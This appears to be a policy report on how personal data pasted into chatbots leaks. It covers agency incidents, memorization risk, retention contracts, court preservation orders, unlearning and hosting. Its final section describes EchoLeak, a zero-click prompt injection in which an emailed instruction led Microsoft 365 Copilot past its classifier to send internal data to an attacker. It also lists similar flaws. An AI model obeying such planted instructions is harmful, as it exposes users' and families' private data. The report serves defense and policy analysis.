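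On 26 February DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters and made Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, acting director (Axios, *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, 2026). The department didn't present the move as a punishment for the uploads, and a DHS official praised Gottumukkala's work to Cybersecurity Dive. Cybersecurity Dive lists the uploads among several controversies, along with a reportedly failed polygraph test and a push to remove the agency's chief information officer. Gottumukkala has denied failing the test.

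For an agency writing its own rules, the exception matters more than the politics. CISA blocked ChatGPT by default, which is about as strict as a policy gets short of a total ban, but the block did not apply to the agency's head, who was likely to handle more sensitive papers than most of the staff it did apply to.

### A spreadsheet in New South Wales

In March 2025 a contractor at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet with 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The data came from a programme that buys out, relocates or adapts flood-damaged homes. The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* confirms that the file contained personal information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. An earlier statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, put the number at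 up to 3,000.

The authority's monitoring systems detected the file, but residents did not hear about it until October. According to *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026), officials explaining the delay told a parliamentary budget hearing that the contractor had used a personal ChatGPT account, so the authority had to ask the contractor for the files and at first received the wrong ones. Forensic analysts then had to sort through more than 10,000 records. The responsible minister received formal notice on 7 July, nearly four months after the upload.

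### How often it happens

The Dutch data protection authority has seen a rise in reports of data breaches caused by employees using chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot at work, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*. An earlier warning from the regulator, covered by Computable, concerned patients' medical data and a telecom employee who had entered a file of customers' addresses into a chatbot. The regulator added that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules.

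Breach reports are a poor measure of how much staff paste into chatbots. An employer can only report what it notices, and a month of uploads in Eindhoven led to one report. A rise in reports could mean that more people are pasting personal data, that more employers are checking for it, or both.

Companies that sell IT services publish more striking percentages. In a survey by Uniserver, a Dutch IT vendor, 55% of municipal employees used AI tools at work, without formal guidelines or support, and 90% of municipalities worried about data breaches or weak data security as a result. NL Times' *Over half of municipal workers are using AI* (2025) reported these figures four days before Eindhoven reported its breach. Uniserver stands to gain from these worries. The 55% also includes everyone who uses AI at all, even just to find a better word, so it doesn't show how many employees paste in case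 files.

Eindhoven's count is the most useful of these figures because it comes from actual uploads rather than survey answers. But it probably leaves out text that staff pasted straight into the chat window, as a caseworker might do to get simpler wording for three paragraphs. If so, 2,368 is a minimum for the month.

### Could the text turn up in someone else's answer?

People often warn that whatever you paste into a chatbot may come out when another person asks it a question. Answering a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so this can't happen straight away by way of memorization. For the caseworker's letter to reach a stranger like that, five things have to happen in turn:

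1. The provider keeps the letter.
2. It uses the letter to train a later model.
3. The letter, or the sensitive part of it, survives filtering.
4. The model memorizes it.
5. Somebody enters a prompt that brings it out.

The provider almost certainly stores what staff paste, at least for a while (step 1). Chatbots that show users their past conversations have to store them, and Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, warns employers that public chatbots may store what staff type. How long the provider keeps it depends on its terms. In March 2026, a year after the upload, the NSW Reconstruction Authority entered its breach in a public register and listed the length of the exposure as "Ongoing".

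Whether the provider trains on the letter also depends on its terms and on the settings of the employee's own account, which the employer can't change and may not know. Only a model trained after the upload can have memorized the letter. If someone claims to have seen last week's document in today's chatbot, the first thing to check is when the developer finished training that version.

Developers often filter and anonymize user text before training on it, as Barberá notes, but they rarely let outsiders measure how well this works. Similar software missed some names in medical records, which is a reason for caution.

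A model is unlikely to memorize a text that occurs only once in its training data, and a pasted letter has far fewer copies in circulation than the Wikipedia passages in the OLMo 2 tests. But the letter may occur more than once in the provider's data. For example, a caseworker might ask for simpler wording, get most of the letter back in the chatbot's answer, and paste that answer in again with a correction. One conversation can easily contain three or four near-copies of the same names and address, which makes memorization more likely.

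The last step depends on who is asking. A stranger doesn't know how the letter begins. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to write out memorized text without knowing any of it beforehand, but they could not choose whose text they got. The estranged relative is in a much better position, because they may have received an earlier letter from the same office with the same opening.

The steps multiply:

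P(leak) = P(kept) × P(used for training) × P(survives filtering) × P(memorized) × P(prompted)

Each factor is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Nobody has published values for all five, so these numbers are made up to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the provider certainly keeps the letter, has a 50% chance of training on it, and misses the sensitive part in filtering half the time. Suppose also that the model has a 1% chance of memorizing that part, and that there is a 1% chance of anyone ever entering the prompt that retrieves it. The chance that the model reveals it is then 1 in 40,000. For 2,368 files with the same odds, the chance that the model reveals sensitive text from at least one is at most about 6%.

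If a relative knows the opening of this particular letter and tries often enough to recover it whenever the model has memorized it, the last factor rises from 1% to nearly 100%, and the chance rises to about 1 in 400. That is still small, but a hundred times larger than for a letter nobody is looking for. An agency that quoted this family an average risk would therefore understate theirs.

The made-up values could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Once the provider has the letter, the town can affect only the first two steps of the chain, by getting the copy deleted or kept out of training before the next model is built.

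### What would count as a confirmed case

A convincing example would have to rule out simpler explanations. The text must have gone into the chatbot before the developer finished collecting training data for the version that produced it. It must not have been on the web, where a crawler could have collected it. It must also be too specific to guess, which excludes most email addresses built from a name. Finally, it must not have been in the second user's prompt, the chatbot's saved memory or a document the chatbot looked up.

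Outsiders would find it hard to meet all of these conditions. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT would not have detected a pasted document, because the team recognised memorized text by finding it on public web pages. They would have counted a confidential letter as new writing.

A developer could test whether its model has memorized user conversations by giving the model the openings of a sample of conversations from its training set, then comparing the results with those for conversations kept out of training. The developer already has both sets of text. Any agency large enough to negotiate with a provider could ask for the result.

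The New South Wales authority says there is no evidence that anyone has published the uploaded data or that a third party has accessed it. It bases this on monitoring of the internet and the dark web, which would catch someone offering the spreadsheet for sale. That monitoring would not detect text stored in a model's parameters or a person reading the contractor's old conversations.

### Faster ways to lose control of a file

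A pasted file can do damage as a stored copy even if no other user ever sees it, so far fewer things have to go wrong than with memorization. According to Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI-chatbot*, the Dutch regulator considers it a data breach as soon as an employee enters personal data without permission, because the company behind the chatbot may then gain unauthorized access to it. For example, a family that told a caseworker about an illness did not agree to share that information with a software company.

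An employee's account is the next weak point. Someone who steals the password can open the conversation and read the full letter, even if the model hasn't memorized it, and without guessing how it begins. The thief needs only the first of the five steps. If the account is personal, the employer can't require a second login check or close the account when the person leaves the job, as the contractor in New South Wales has.

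Shared links are easier to overlook. Some chatbots let users create a web link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can read it. A caseworker who sends a colleague such a link to show how well the chatbot simplified a letter also shares the original, because it is at the top of the same conversation. If the link ends up on a public page, a crawler may copy the conversation into another developer's training data, and no setting in the first chatbot could have prevented this.

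These harms don't depend on training, so switching off training in a chatbot's settings doesn't prevent them. An agency that worries mainly that the AI will learn its secrets could turn off that setting, feel safe, and leave years of case files in its employees' private accounts. Agencies would do better to ask who can open a pasted file today.

### Blocking, training and approved tools

The three public bodies and their neighbours have tried most of the obvious responses:

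| Response | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking public chatbots | Eindhoven, CISA | Phones, home computers and exceptions |
| Blocking uploads that contain personal data | New South Wales | Text without recognisable names or numbers |
| Limiting bulk downloads from case systems | New South Wales | Single letters |
| Written rules and training | New South Wales | People who know the rule and are in a hurry |
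| An approved alternative | Copilot in Eindhoven | Staff who prefer another tool |

There is little evidence on which of these works best, because the agencies have not published before-and-after measurements. The New South Wales upload broke the government's existing IT policies, so a written rule had not been enough to prevent it. The independent review called for improvements in the authority's governance, training and data security, including more regular reviews of its controls.

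Blocking surely reduces uploads from work computers, but nobody knows how many of them move to phones, where the employer can't see them. If Eindhoven repeated its 30-day analysis, it would very likely find almost no uploads to ChatGPT, but that might only mean that staff were uploading files in ways the city doesn't log. A better test would introduce the approved tool in some departments a few months before others, and survey staff anonymously in both groups about what they paste and where.

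Staff want to use these tools, which is the best argument for offering an approved one. Eindhoven acknowledged that AI had clear benefits for its employees' work. According to *Much greater openness and collaboration within government on GenAI*, by the Dutch research institute TNO, government organisations that TNO spoke to had also seen that staff were keen to use free tools such as ChatGPT. Lintermans argues that outright bans rarely work because people find ways around them. That is plausible, though Lintermans' company sells workshops on using AI safely.

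Dutch public bodies' generative AI applications grew from 8 to 81 in a year, according to NL Digital Government, with local councils leading on chatbots and internal assistants. One alternative to public chatbots is GovChat-NL, an open-source platform that the Dutch Algorithm Register lists for the municipality of Meierijstad. In the register entry, the developers say public authorities have full control over how the platform processes their data, but a council would still have to check where the underlying model runs and who can read the logs.

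Even with an approved tool, the caseworker's letter leaves the city's systems unless the model runs on them. Copilot sends the letter to a supplier, but under an agreement with the city that can limit storage and training. When an employee uses a personal ChatGPT account, the provider makes any promises to the employee, not the city. For a town that can't run its own model, moving staff from personal accounts to a tool covered by a city agreement is probably the largest improvement available.

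Limits on downloads deserve more attention than they get. The Australian contractor could export more than 12,000 rows from a case system at once. If the system had released one case at a time, the same lapse would have exposed one household. Such a limit also reduces the damage when staff send a file to a private email account or lose a memory stick, and the agency can set it without relying on an AI company's promises.

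## Contracts and hosting: the Massachusetts assistant and the court order to keep chat logs

An employer that moves staff from private chatbot accounts to an approved tool gets a contract under which it can hold the provider responsible for training, storage and deletion. Massachusetts signed such a contract for its whole executive branch in 2026. A year earlier, the court in a New York copyright lawsuit had ordered chat logs to be kept, showing that a court can make a provider keep data it has promised to delete.

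### The Massachusetts assistant

Massachusetts launched a ChatGPT assistant for nearly 40,000 state employees on 13 February 2026, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. CommonWealth Beacon reports that the three-year contract with OpenAI costs about $4.3 million a year, or roughly $9 per employee per month. Caseworkers at the Department of Children and Families, whose files resemble the letter in this report's running example, can use the assistant. Governor Maura Healey called Massachusetts the first state to do this, but Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah as states that already had similar tools.

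The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* says that the assistant runs in a walled-off environment that "does not train public AI models" on employees' data. A provider could keep that promise and still train a private model on the state's prompts. Technology Secretary Jason Snyder went further, telling CommonWealth Beacon that OpenAI may not use the data to train any AI models. If the contract matches Snyder's statement, text that a caseworker pastes in should never reach a model's parameters.

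Snyder said that "OpenAI is obligated to ensure that our data remains in Massachusetts". It is unclear from his published remarks whether he meant servers inside the state or just a workspace that belongs to the state.

Snyder also said that neither managers nor other users can see an employee's prompts. The state logs system activity for security, audit and compliance, and according to the FAQs, staff will review those logs only through proper legal and administrative processes. OpenAI offers Enterprise customers a Compliance API, which lets an organisation's own software read its users' conversations. If the state has access to this API, only a policy prevents managers from seeing prompts, and a later administration could change it.

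According to the FAQs, ChatGPT's memory feature may keep specific facts from earlier conversations, such as a user's role or preferences. The FAQs also state that employees who want to use ChatGPT for work must use the licence the state assigns them and should not use the app on their own phones. This is the right rule, given what happened in Eindhoven and New South Wales, but it works only if employees follow it.

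### What the critics dispute

Most objections are about what outsiders can check. In February, the advocacy group Progressive Mass complained in *Tell Gov. Healey* that the state had not released the contract, so residents could not know how it handles sensitive data. According to The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026), State Representative Erika Uyterhoeven said the contract lacked clear privacy protections and alleged conflicts of interest on the advisory board that recommended OpenAI. The state says its procurement process was rigorous and transparent.

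The Shoestring, a news site in western Massachusetts, also asked for records on the state's other AI tools. The technology office had catalogued 40 uses and withheld all details of 31. For the nine it released, the spreadsheet's columns for privacy impact assessments were blank, although some of those tools process social security numbers and Medicaid data. The assessments may still have been done, but a spokesperson did not directly answer the question.

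These other tools may carry more risk than the ChatGPT assistant. One summarises calls about food benefits and saves the summary to the caller's file. It had handled about 400 calls by April 2026, and its documentation still listed the plan for interaction data as to be defined. A similar tool for the state's Medicaid programme runs on the servers of the consulting firm Accenture, not in the state's own protected environment. A resident who hears that "the state's AI is walled off" could easily assume this is true of all these tools.

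In October 2026, after a series of AI hacking incidents, CommonWealth Beacon went back to state officials. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that officials still considered the data safe and that advocates still had concerns. Outsiders would find the dispute hard to resolve because it depends on the wording of the contract and on the technical reviews that Snyder says the state conducts regularly.

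### What providers promise to whom

A company can make very different promises to a caseworker with a private account and to the state that employs them. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the terms for each kind of customer. The last column of the table shows whether the court order described below applied to that customer.

| Customer | Who controls how long chats are kept | Removal from OpenAI's systems | Training on the text | 2025 order |
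|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | The user | Within 30 days of deletion | Depends on the user's setting | Covered |
| ChatGPT Team, now called Business | Each user | Within 30 days of deletion | Not by default | Covered |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators | Within 30 days of deletion | Not by default | Exempt |
| API, the interface for programmers | The customer, through its settings | Logs go after 30 days | Not by default | Covered |
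| API with zero data retention | Nobody, since OpenAI stores nothing | Nothing to remove | Not by default | Exempt |

The 30 days start when somebody deletes the conversation or when it reaches the time limit set by administrators. An Enterprise customer that never sets a limit could keep pasted case files for ten years without breaking the terms. On the Team plan, each caseworker decides how long to keep conversations, so the town can't promise a family that their letter will be deleted by a particular date.

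The government version of ChatGPT follows the Enterprise terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* promises the same retention policies, no training on customer data, and tighter access restrictions.

Other providers also distinguish between consumers and organisations. In autumn 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats. It extended retention to five years for those who agreed and kept it at 30 days for those who declined. The change did not apply to business and government customers. Terms change quickly, so an agency should rely on the version attached to its own contract.

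Human review gets less attention than training but may matter more for the family. A person at the provider who reads the letter learns everything in it, without needing a prefix or 100,000 tries. In its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini app, Google warned consumers that reviewers read some conversations and that it could keep the reviewed copies for up to three years, even after the user deleted the chat. An agency's contract should name the circumstances in which the provider's staff may open a conversation, such as a security incident or suspected abuse, and require the provider to give the agency a record each time it happens.

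Almost every retention promise in OpenAI's list has an exception for data the law requires the company to keep.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The exception applied in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and learned that OpenAI was routinely deleting some of its output logs. At a conference in January 2025, the magistrate judge refused their request that OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether OpenAI could separate out or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to deletion.

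After the publishers asked again, Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete, until further notice. The order included data that OpenAI would have deleted at a user's request or because of "numerous privacy laws and regulations", and it had no geographical limit. Wang noted that OpenAI still hadn't said in its latest responses whether it would set such data aside without a court order.

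The order covered the users marked in the table, including people on the free plan and business customers on the Team plan. If a small town had bought Team, signed the agreement and told its caseworkers to delete conversations about families, those conversations would still have been kept.

Customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Enterprise customers did have logs, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that it had not meant to include them. A judge in another case could decide otherwise, so zero retention is the stronger protection. However, it also leaves the agency without a record at the provider if it later needs to find out what an employee pasted.

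OpenAI appealed, and in October the two sides reached an agreement. The resulting *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to keep new data as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already saved, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also continue to preserve the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers named, wherever those users are.

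OpenAI says the saved data dates from April to September 2025, a period that begins before the order. The 30-day deletion period probably explains the earlier start, since a chat that a user deleted in late April would still have been on OpenAI's systems on 13 May. The company says that it stores the data separately, that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it, and that it has not given the data to the publishers.

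Whether OpenAI had to keep data uploaded from public bodies depended partly on when deletion was requested. Eindhoven asked OpenAI to delete its staff's uploads after the duty had ended, and European requests were exempt by then. If the city had asked in June, OpenAI would have had to keep the files. The Australian contractor who uploaded 12,000 rows of flood victims' data in March 2025 used a personal account. Australia is not on the list of exempt places, so if the contractor deleted that conversation during the summer of 2025, OpenAI is probably still required to hold a copy. Neither the authority nor OpenAI has published enough to show whether this happened.

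The State of Utah's draft privacy alert, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) May Not Keep Your Secrets* (August 2025), warned that deleted data may survive elsewhere and listed court orders and subpoenas first among the reasons.

### Twenty million conversations

A second dispute in the same lawsuit was about chats that nobody had deleted. OpenAI routinely keeps tens of billions of conversation logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The publishers wanted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and hand over only those, but Wang rejected this. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders and rejected the argument that producing the logs would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

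The sample was random and spanned December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers. The second order therefore did not cover Team users and ordinary API customers, whose deleted data the first order had included.

If the sample was drawn from a pool of 10 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 500 chance of selection, and an office whose staff had 1,000 consumer chats in the pool had an 86% chance that at least one was selected. With a pool of 50 billion, the office's chance falls to 33%. These are rough estimates because the true size of the pool for those two years isn't public, but they show that a sample of a fraction of a percent of all chats can still include chats from many offices.

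OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations before producing them. This helps, but it can miss revealing phrases such as "the firefighter's two daughters". In March 2026 the court added the 88 million logs from before OpenAI's copyright filter.

The family in the letter has no part in the copyright lawsuit. Their details could end up in the evidence only because someone in an office they depend on used a consumer chatbot in those years.

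The state, like OpenAI, can face demands for its records. The federal government has demanded detailed records on food-benefit recipients from the states, and Massachusetts is one of 21 states fighting this in court. Judges had blocked the demands twice by February 2026. The Shoestring points out that nobody knows whether the demands would cover the AI-written call summaries, since the executive order behind the demands covers "data generated by" federally funded state programmes. A contract with OpenAI does not affect the answer. Summaries are safe from such demands only if the state never created them or has already deleted them.

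### Deleting a log and removing text from a model

When OpenAI deletes a chat, it erases a record that its software can find by user and date. The 30-day promises in the table all apply to records like this. A model trained on the letter contains no such record, so deleting the log does not remove anything the model memorized.

In February 2026, Massachusetts's health department asked suppliers for information about a Medicaid programme that finds other insurers who should pay a patient's bills. According to The Shoestring, the draft contract, unlike the OpenAI contract, doesn't forbid training on the state's Medicaid data, and suppliers would be expected to refine their models on it. To prevent leaks, the draft would require suppliers to return or destroy any processed data when the contract ends.

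A supplier could comply by wiping every file and still keep a fine-tuned model that has memorized some patients' records. The clause would be much stronger if it also required the supplier to destroy all models trained on the data, their backups, and any smaller models trained to imitate them. It should also cover requests from patients to erase their records during the contract, while the model is in use.

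### What unlearning can show

Researchers call the removal of particular training data from a finished model "unlearning". The reliable way is to train again without the data. A developer can reduce the computation this takes by dividing the training data into portions and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This usually makes the system less accurate, and retraining a large commercial model to honour one family's request is not feasible. A town could retrain its drafting tool, because it would only have to repeat the fine-tuning from the original base model. It would also have to remove every near-copy of the letter and test whether the new model exposes families that the old one did not.

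Most research is about approximate methods, which adjust the finished model's parameters to make the unwanted text less likely, while continuing to train on other text so that the model keeps its abilities. The result often looks convincing, because the model no longer completes the letter, it answers questions about the letter wrongly or declines to answer, and it does about as well as before on general tests.

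Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that quantization can reverse much of the unlearning. Quantization means rounding a model's parameters to fewer digits, which people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. With the methods that try to preserve a model's abilities, about 21% of the targeted knowledge remained after unlearning. Rounding the parameters to four bits raised that to 83%, because the methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding wiped out most of the changes. Similarly, in the experiments with books, instruction training hid passages from users and fine-tuning on a novelist's work brought them back.

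If a mother asks whether the model has forgotten her letter, the provider would ideally show that it behaves like a model that never saw the letter, but producing that second model requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. The next best test is the matched comparison with similar letters from after the training cutoff. If her letter still scores above them, the model has not forgotten it. A score far below them is also a bad sign, because an unusually low probability reveals that somebody asked for the letter's removal, and therefore that it was in the training data. A score in the middle of their range is consistent with successful removal, but the provider would have to repeat the test after rounding and after further training. The provider would also need a copy of the letter for each test, so the mother would have to hand over the text she wants removed.

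For now, an agency can verify deletions from its own files and hold a provider to a promise to delete logs. It has no comparable way to confirm that text has been removed from a trained model, so a promise not to train on its data is worth more than a promise to remove the data later.

### Who can read the letter under each arrangement

A contract governs what a provider may do with the text it holds, and the hosting arrangement determines how much it holds. The main hosting options differ chiefly in who could read the caseworker's letter.

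| Arrangement | Who could read a pasted letter | Outside check on security |
|---|---|---|
| Shared commercial service | The user, the agency's administrators, a few of the provider's staff | Private audits |
| Government cloud | The same people, with tighter limits on the provider's staff | FedRAMP, or Defense Department impact levels 4 and 5 |
| Disconnected network | Cleared users and administrators | Impact level 6 and above |
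| Open-weight model on the agency's machines | The agency's users and administrators | None for the model; the agency approves its own system |
| Hardware-protected computing | In principle the user alone | The chip maker's signed statement of which software is running |

A "government cloud" can mean several things. ChatGPT for FedRAMP is a service that OpenAI owns and runs for the customer. ChatGPT Gov is a front end that an agency installs and manages in its own Microsoft Azure cloud account, so Microsoft is also involved and the agency does more of the work. An existing Enterprise workspace can't be switched to the FedRAMP version, but OpenAI will move its users and their conversations once to a new workspace, where administrators must redo the settings. The government version also had fewer features in 2026. For example, its web search was limited to stored copies of pages.

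### What FedRAMP certifies

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's security scheme for cloud services. A provider submits evidence about its security, which federal agencies can reuse instead of each starting from scratch. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the scheme now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an Authorization to Operate, which a federal agency grants separately.

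In 2026, FedRAMP replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes, A to D. According to FedRAMP (2026), Class A is an entry tier, Class B corresponds to the old Low level and Class C to Moderate. Providers could adopt the new rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from 1 January 2027, FedScoop reports. The older route, Rev5, stops taking new services on 11 June 2027, and FedRAMP will keep existing Rev5 certifications active until at least the end of 2028. An agency comparing two products may therefore see one labelled "Moderate" and the other "Class C" for some time.

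*Healey's OpenAI state contract and why it matters to you* (electerika, February 2026) criticised Massachusetts for choosing a supplier that relied on Microsoft's FedRAMP certification at the highest level and had none of its own. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached FedRAMP Moderate through 20x, the scheme's faster new route. The FedRAMP marketplace entry linked from the announcement dates the certification to 9 January, labels it a pilot, and lists one agency letter of authorization. The criticism is therefore partly out of date, although Moderate is still a level below Microsoft's certification. FedRAMP binds federal agencies and not states, so Massachusetts is free to buy either version.

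The certificate rests on evidence about how the provider runs its service. OpenAI lists security indicators, automated validation and continuing visibility into operations. This evidence bears directly on some of the letter's risks, such as an intruder getting into the stored chats. Under the 2026 rules, providers largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. So two services in Class C may protect the same letter differently, and an agency has to read the package to find out how.

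None of that evidence is about what the model has memorized. Rev5 takes its controls from a NIST catalogue published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the catalogue contains no extraction test, no membership test and no measure of how often a model repeats its training text. A service could pass every control and still reveal people's addresses from its model's pretraining data, because a logged-in user would get them through the normal interface. When FedRAMP moved ChatGPT Enterprise up its queue, it noted that the product guarantees data separation and protection. Those guarantees help protect text that staff paste in, but they don't affect what the model learned before the agency became a customer. An agency that cares about both has to ask the developer for memorization results separately.

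A certificate also can't override a court order. France's scheme, SecNumCloud, tries to solve part of that problem by keeping foreign law from reaching the data. Its current version requires a provider to have its headquarters in the European Union and limits owners from outside the EU to 24% of the company each and 39% together. An order like Wang's would have much less force against such a provider, but a French judge could still issue a similar one. Like FedRAMP, SecNumCloud certifies the cloud and doesn't cover the model's training data.

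### Military and disconnected networks

The US Defense Department grades cloud systems by impact level. Level 5 is the highest for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives all service members and civilian staff access to generative AI for data up to Level 5, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and the department uses "Impact Level 7" for systems above that.

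Frontier models now run at those upper levels. In May 2026 *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Defense Department's new name), announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on the department's classified networks.

Running a model on a network cut off from the internet removes several of the routes described in this report. The provider's ordinary staff can't open the logs, nobody outside can send the model a prompt, and the logs can't enter the developer's next training run unless somebody carries them out. The risk between colleagues remains. If the department fine-tuned a model on secret reports from one operation, every cleared user of that model could try to extract them, including people with no need to know about the operation. Separate models for separate groups would limit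 this risk but would be expensive. A disconnected model also still contains whatever it memorized in pretraining.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a ban on deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought on the open market. Such terms of use restrict what officials may do with the system, but they do little to protect a person whose file a cleared colleague opens without good reason.

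### The agency's own machines

An agency can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the parameters, and run it in its own building. It then has no provider that could log its prompts, change the terms or receive a subpoena for the prompts. A court would have to seek them from the agency, which would then know about the request. Of the ordinary arrangements, this one best protects a letter pasted into a prompt.

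If a town hosts the model itself, nobody certifies the setup, and the town's own staff must patch the servers, control access and decide how long to keep logs. A small town may do this worse than a large cloud company. A badly secured server in the town hall can expose more letters than a well-run service with a mediocre contract. Models that run on modest hardware are also weaker, and the Pythia results show that small models can still reproduce addresses from their training data.

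The open weights give the town access to token probabilities, which a contract with a chatbot company usually doesn't, so it can run a matched comparison on its own documents and repeat it at any time. The town also has a fixed version of the model, so last year's result still applies until the town changes the model.

### Hardware-protected computing

Hardware-protected computing, often called confidential computing, is meant to give a town the convenience of somebody else's machines without letting their owner read the letter. The process works roughly like this:

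1. The cloud provider's processor sets aside a protected area of memory, which it encrypts with a key that the provider's own administrators can't read.
2. The processor measures the software loaded there, by computing a short fingerprint of it, and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip maker built in.
3. The town's computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it expects.
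4. Only if they match does the town's computer send the letter, encrypted so that only the protected area can open it.
5. The model answers inside the protected area and encrypts the reply before it leaves.

With this arrangement, an administrator at the cloud company who looks at the machine's memory sees only scrambled data, and a court order to the company for the contents of old prompts should turn up nothing readable. The protection against court orders depends on the software, because the fingerprint proves only which program is running, and a program that writes every prompt to an ordinary log would also have a valid fingerprint. Someone the town trusts has to read the code, or at least confirm that others have.

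The town also has to trust the chip. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that can defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000 attached to a server's memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the building, the party the town was trying to keep out. For most towns, the chip's protections still reduce the number of people who could read the letter from a sizeable group of administrators to a few who would have to tamper with hardware deliberately.

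The protected area also doesn't stop a model from revealing training data it has memorized, because users still send it prompts and receive its answers as usual. If the town connects the model to its own files, the assistant can still show a document to an employee who shouldn't see it, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted in an email, however well protected the hardware is.

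## Leaks from documents an assistant can read: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Word and Teams, and Eindhoven made it the approved replacement for public chatbots. In June 2025 security researchers published EchoLeak, a flaw that could have let an outsider steal internal data from a Copilot user by sending the user an email. The user did not have to click on anything, and the model had not memorized any of the data.

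### How Copilot answers from mail and files

Suppose the caseworker asks Copilot what the department last promised the mother. An assistant of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. The software searches the material that the caseworker may open. For Copilot, this includes the mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats.
2. It picks the passages that best match the question.
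3. It puts those passages into one prompt, together with the question and the developer's own instructions.
4. The model writes an answer from that prompt.
5. The caseworker's screen shows the answer, including any links or pictures in it.

The family's letter enters the prompt at step 3, so the model can quote it without having memorized it. But the mailbox also contains text that outsiders wrote. When the caseworker asks about the family, the search may well pick up an email from a relative, which then goes into the same prompt as the letter.

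### One email and no click

Aim Labs, the research team of Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that an attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that brought the email into the prompt, the model could follow those instructions and put internal data into a web request that reached the attacker's server.

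Anything in the prompt could leak, including earlier messages in the conversation and files that Copilot had fetched. The attacker could not simply download the whole mailbox, but a caseworker's conversations with an assistant are mostly about families, so even a small part of the mailbox could expose sensitive information about them.

Microsoft had several protections against this kind of attack. A classifier was meant to catch malicious instructions before they reached the model, and other protections removed outside links from answers, limited which websites the browser could load pictures from, and showed users the sources of an answer. The Aim Labs team got past all of them. As far as the team knew, no administrator setting or user action could have prevented the attack, so a town that had followed all of Microsoft's advice would still have been exposed.

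Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch about four months later, in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records list the attack as requiring no account and no action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

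### Later flaws of the same kind

Researchers have since found similar flaws in Copilot and in ChatGPT.

| Flaw | Assistant | What the user had to do | How data could leave | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask an ordinary question | Automatic web request | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) |
| ShadowLeak (2025) | ChatGPT's Deep Research | Use it with a Gmail inbox connected | Web request from the provider's side | – |
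| SearchLeak (2026) | Copilot Enterprise Search | Click a link | Web request through Bing | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) |
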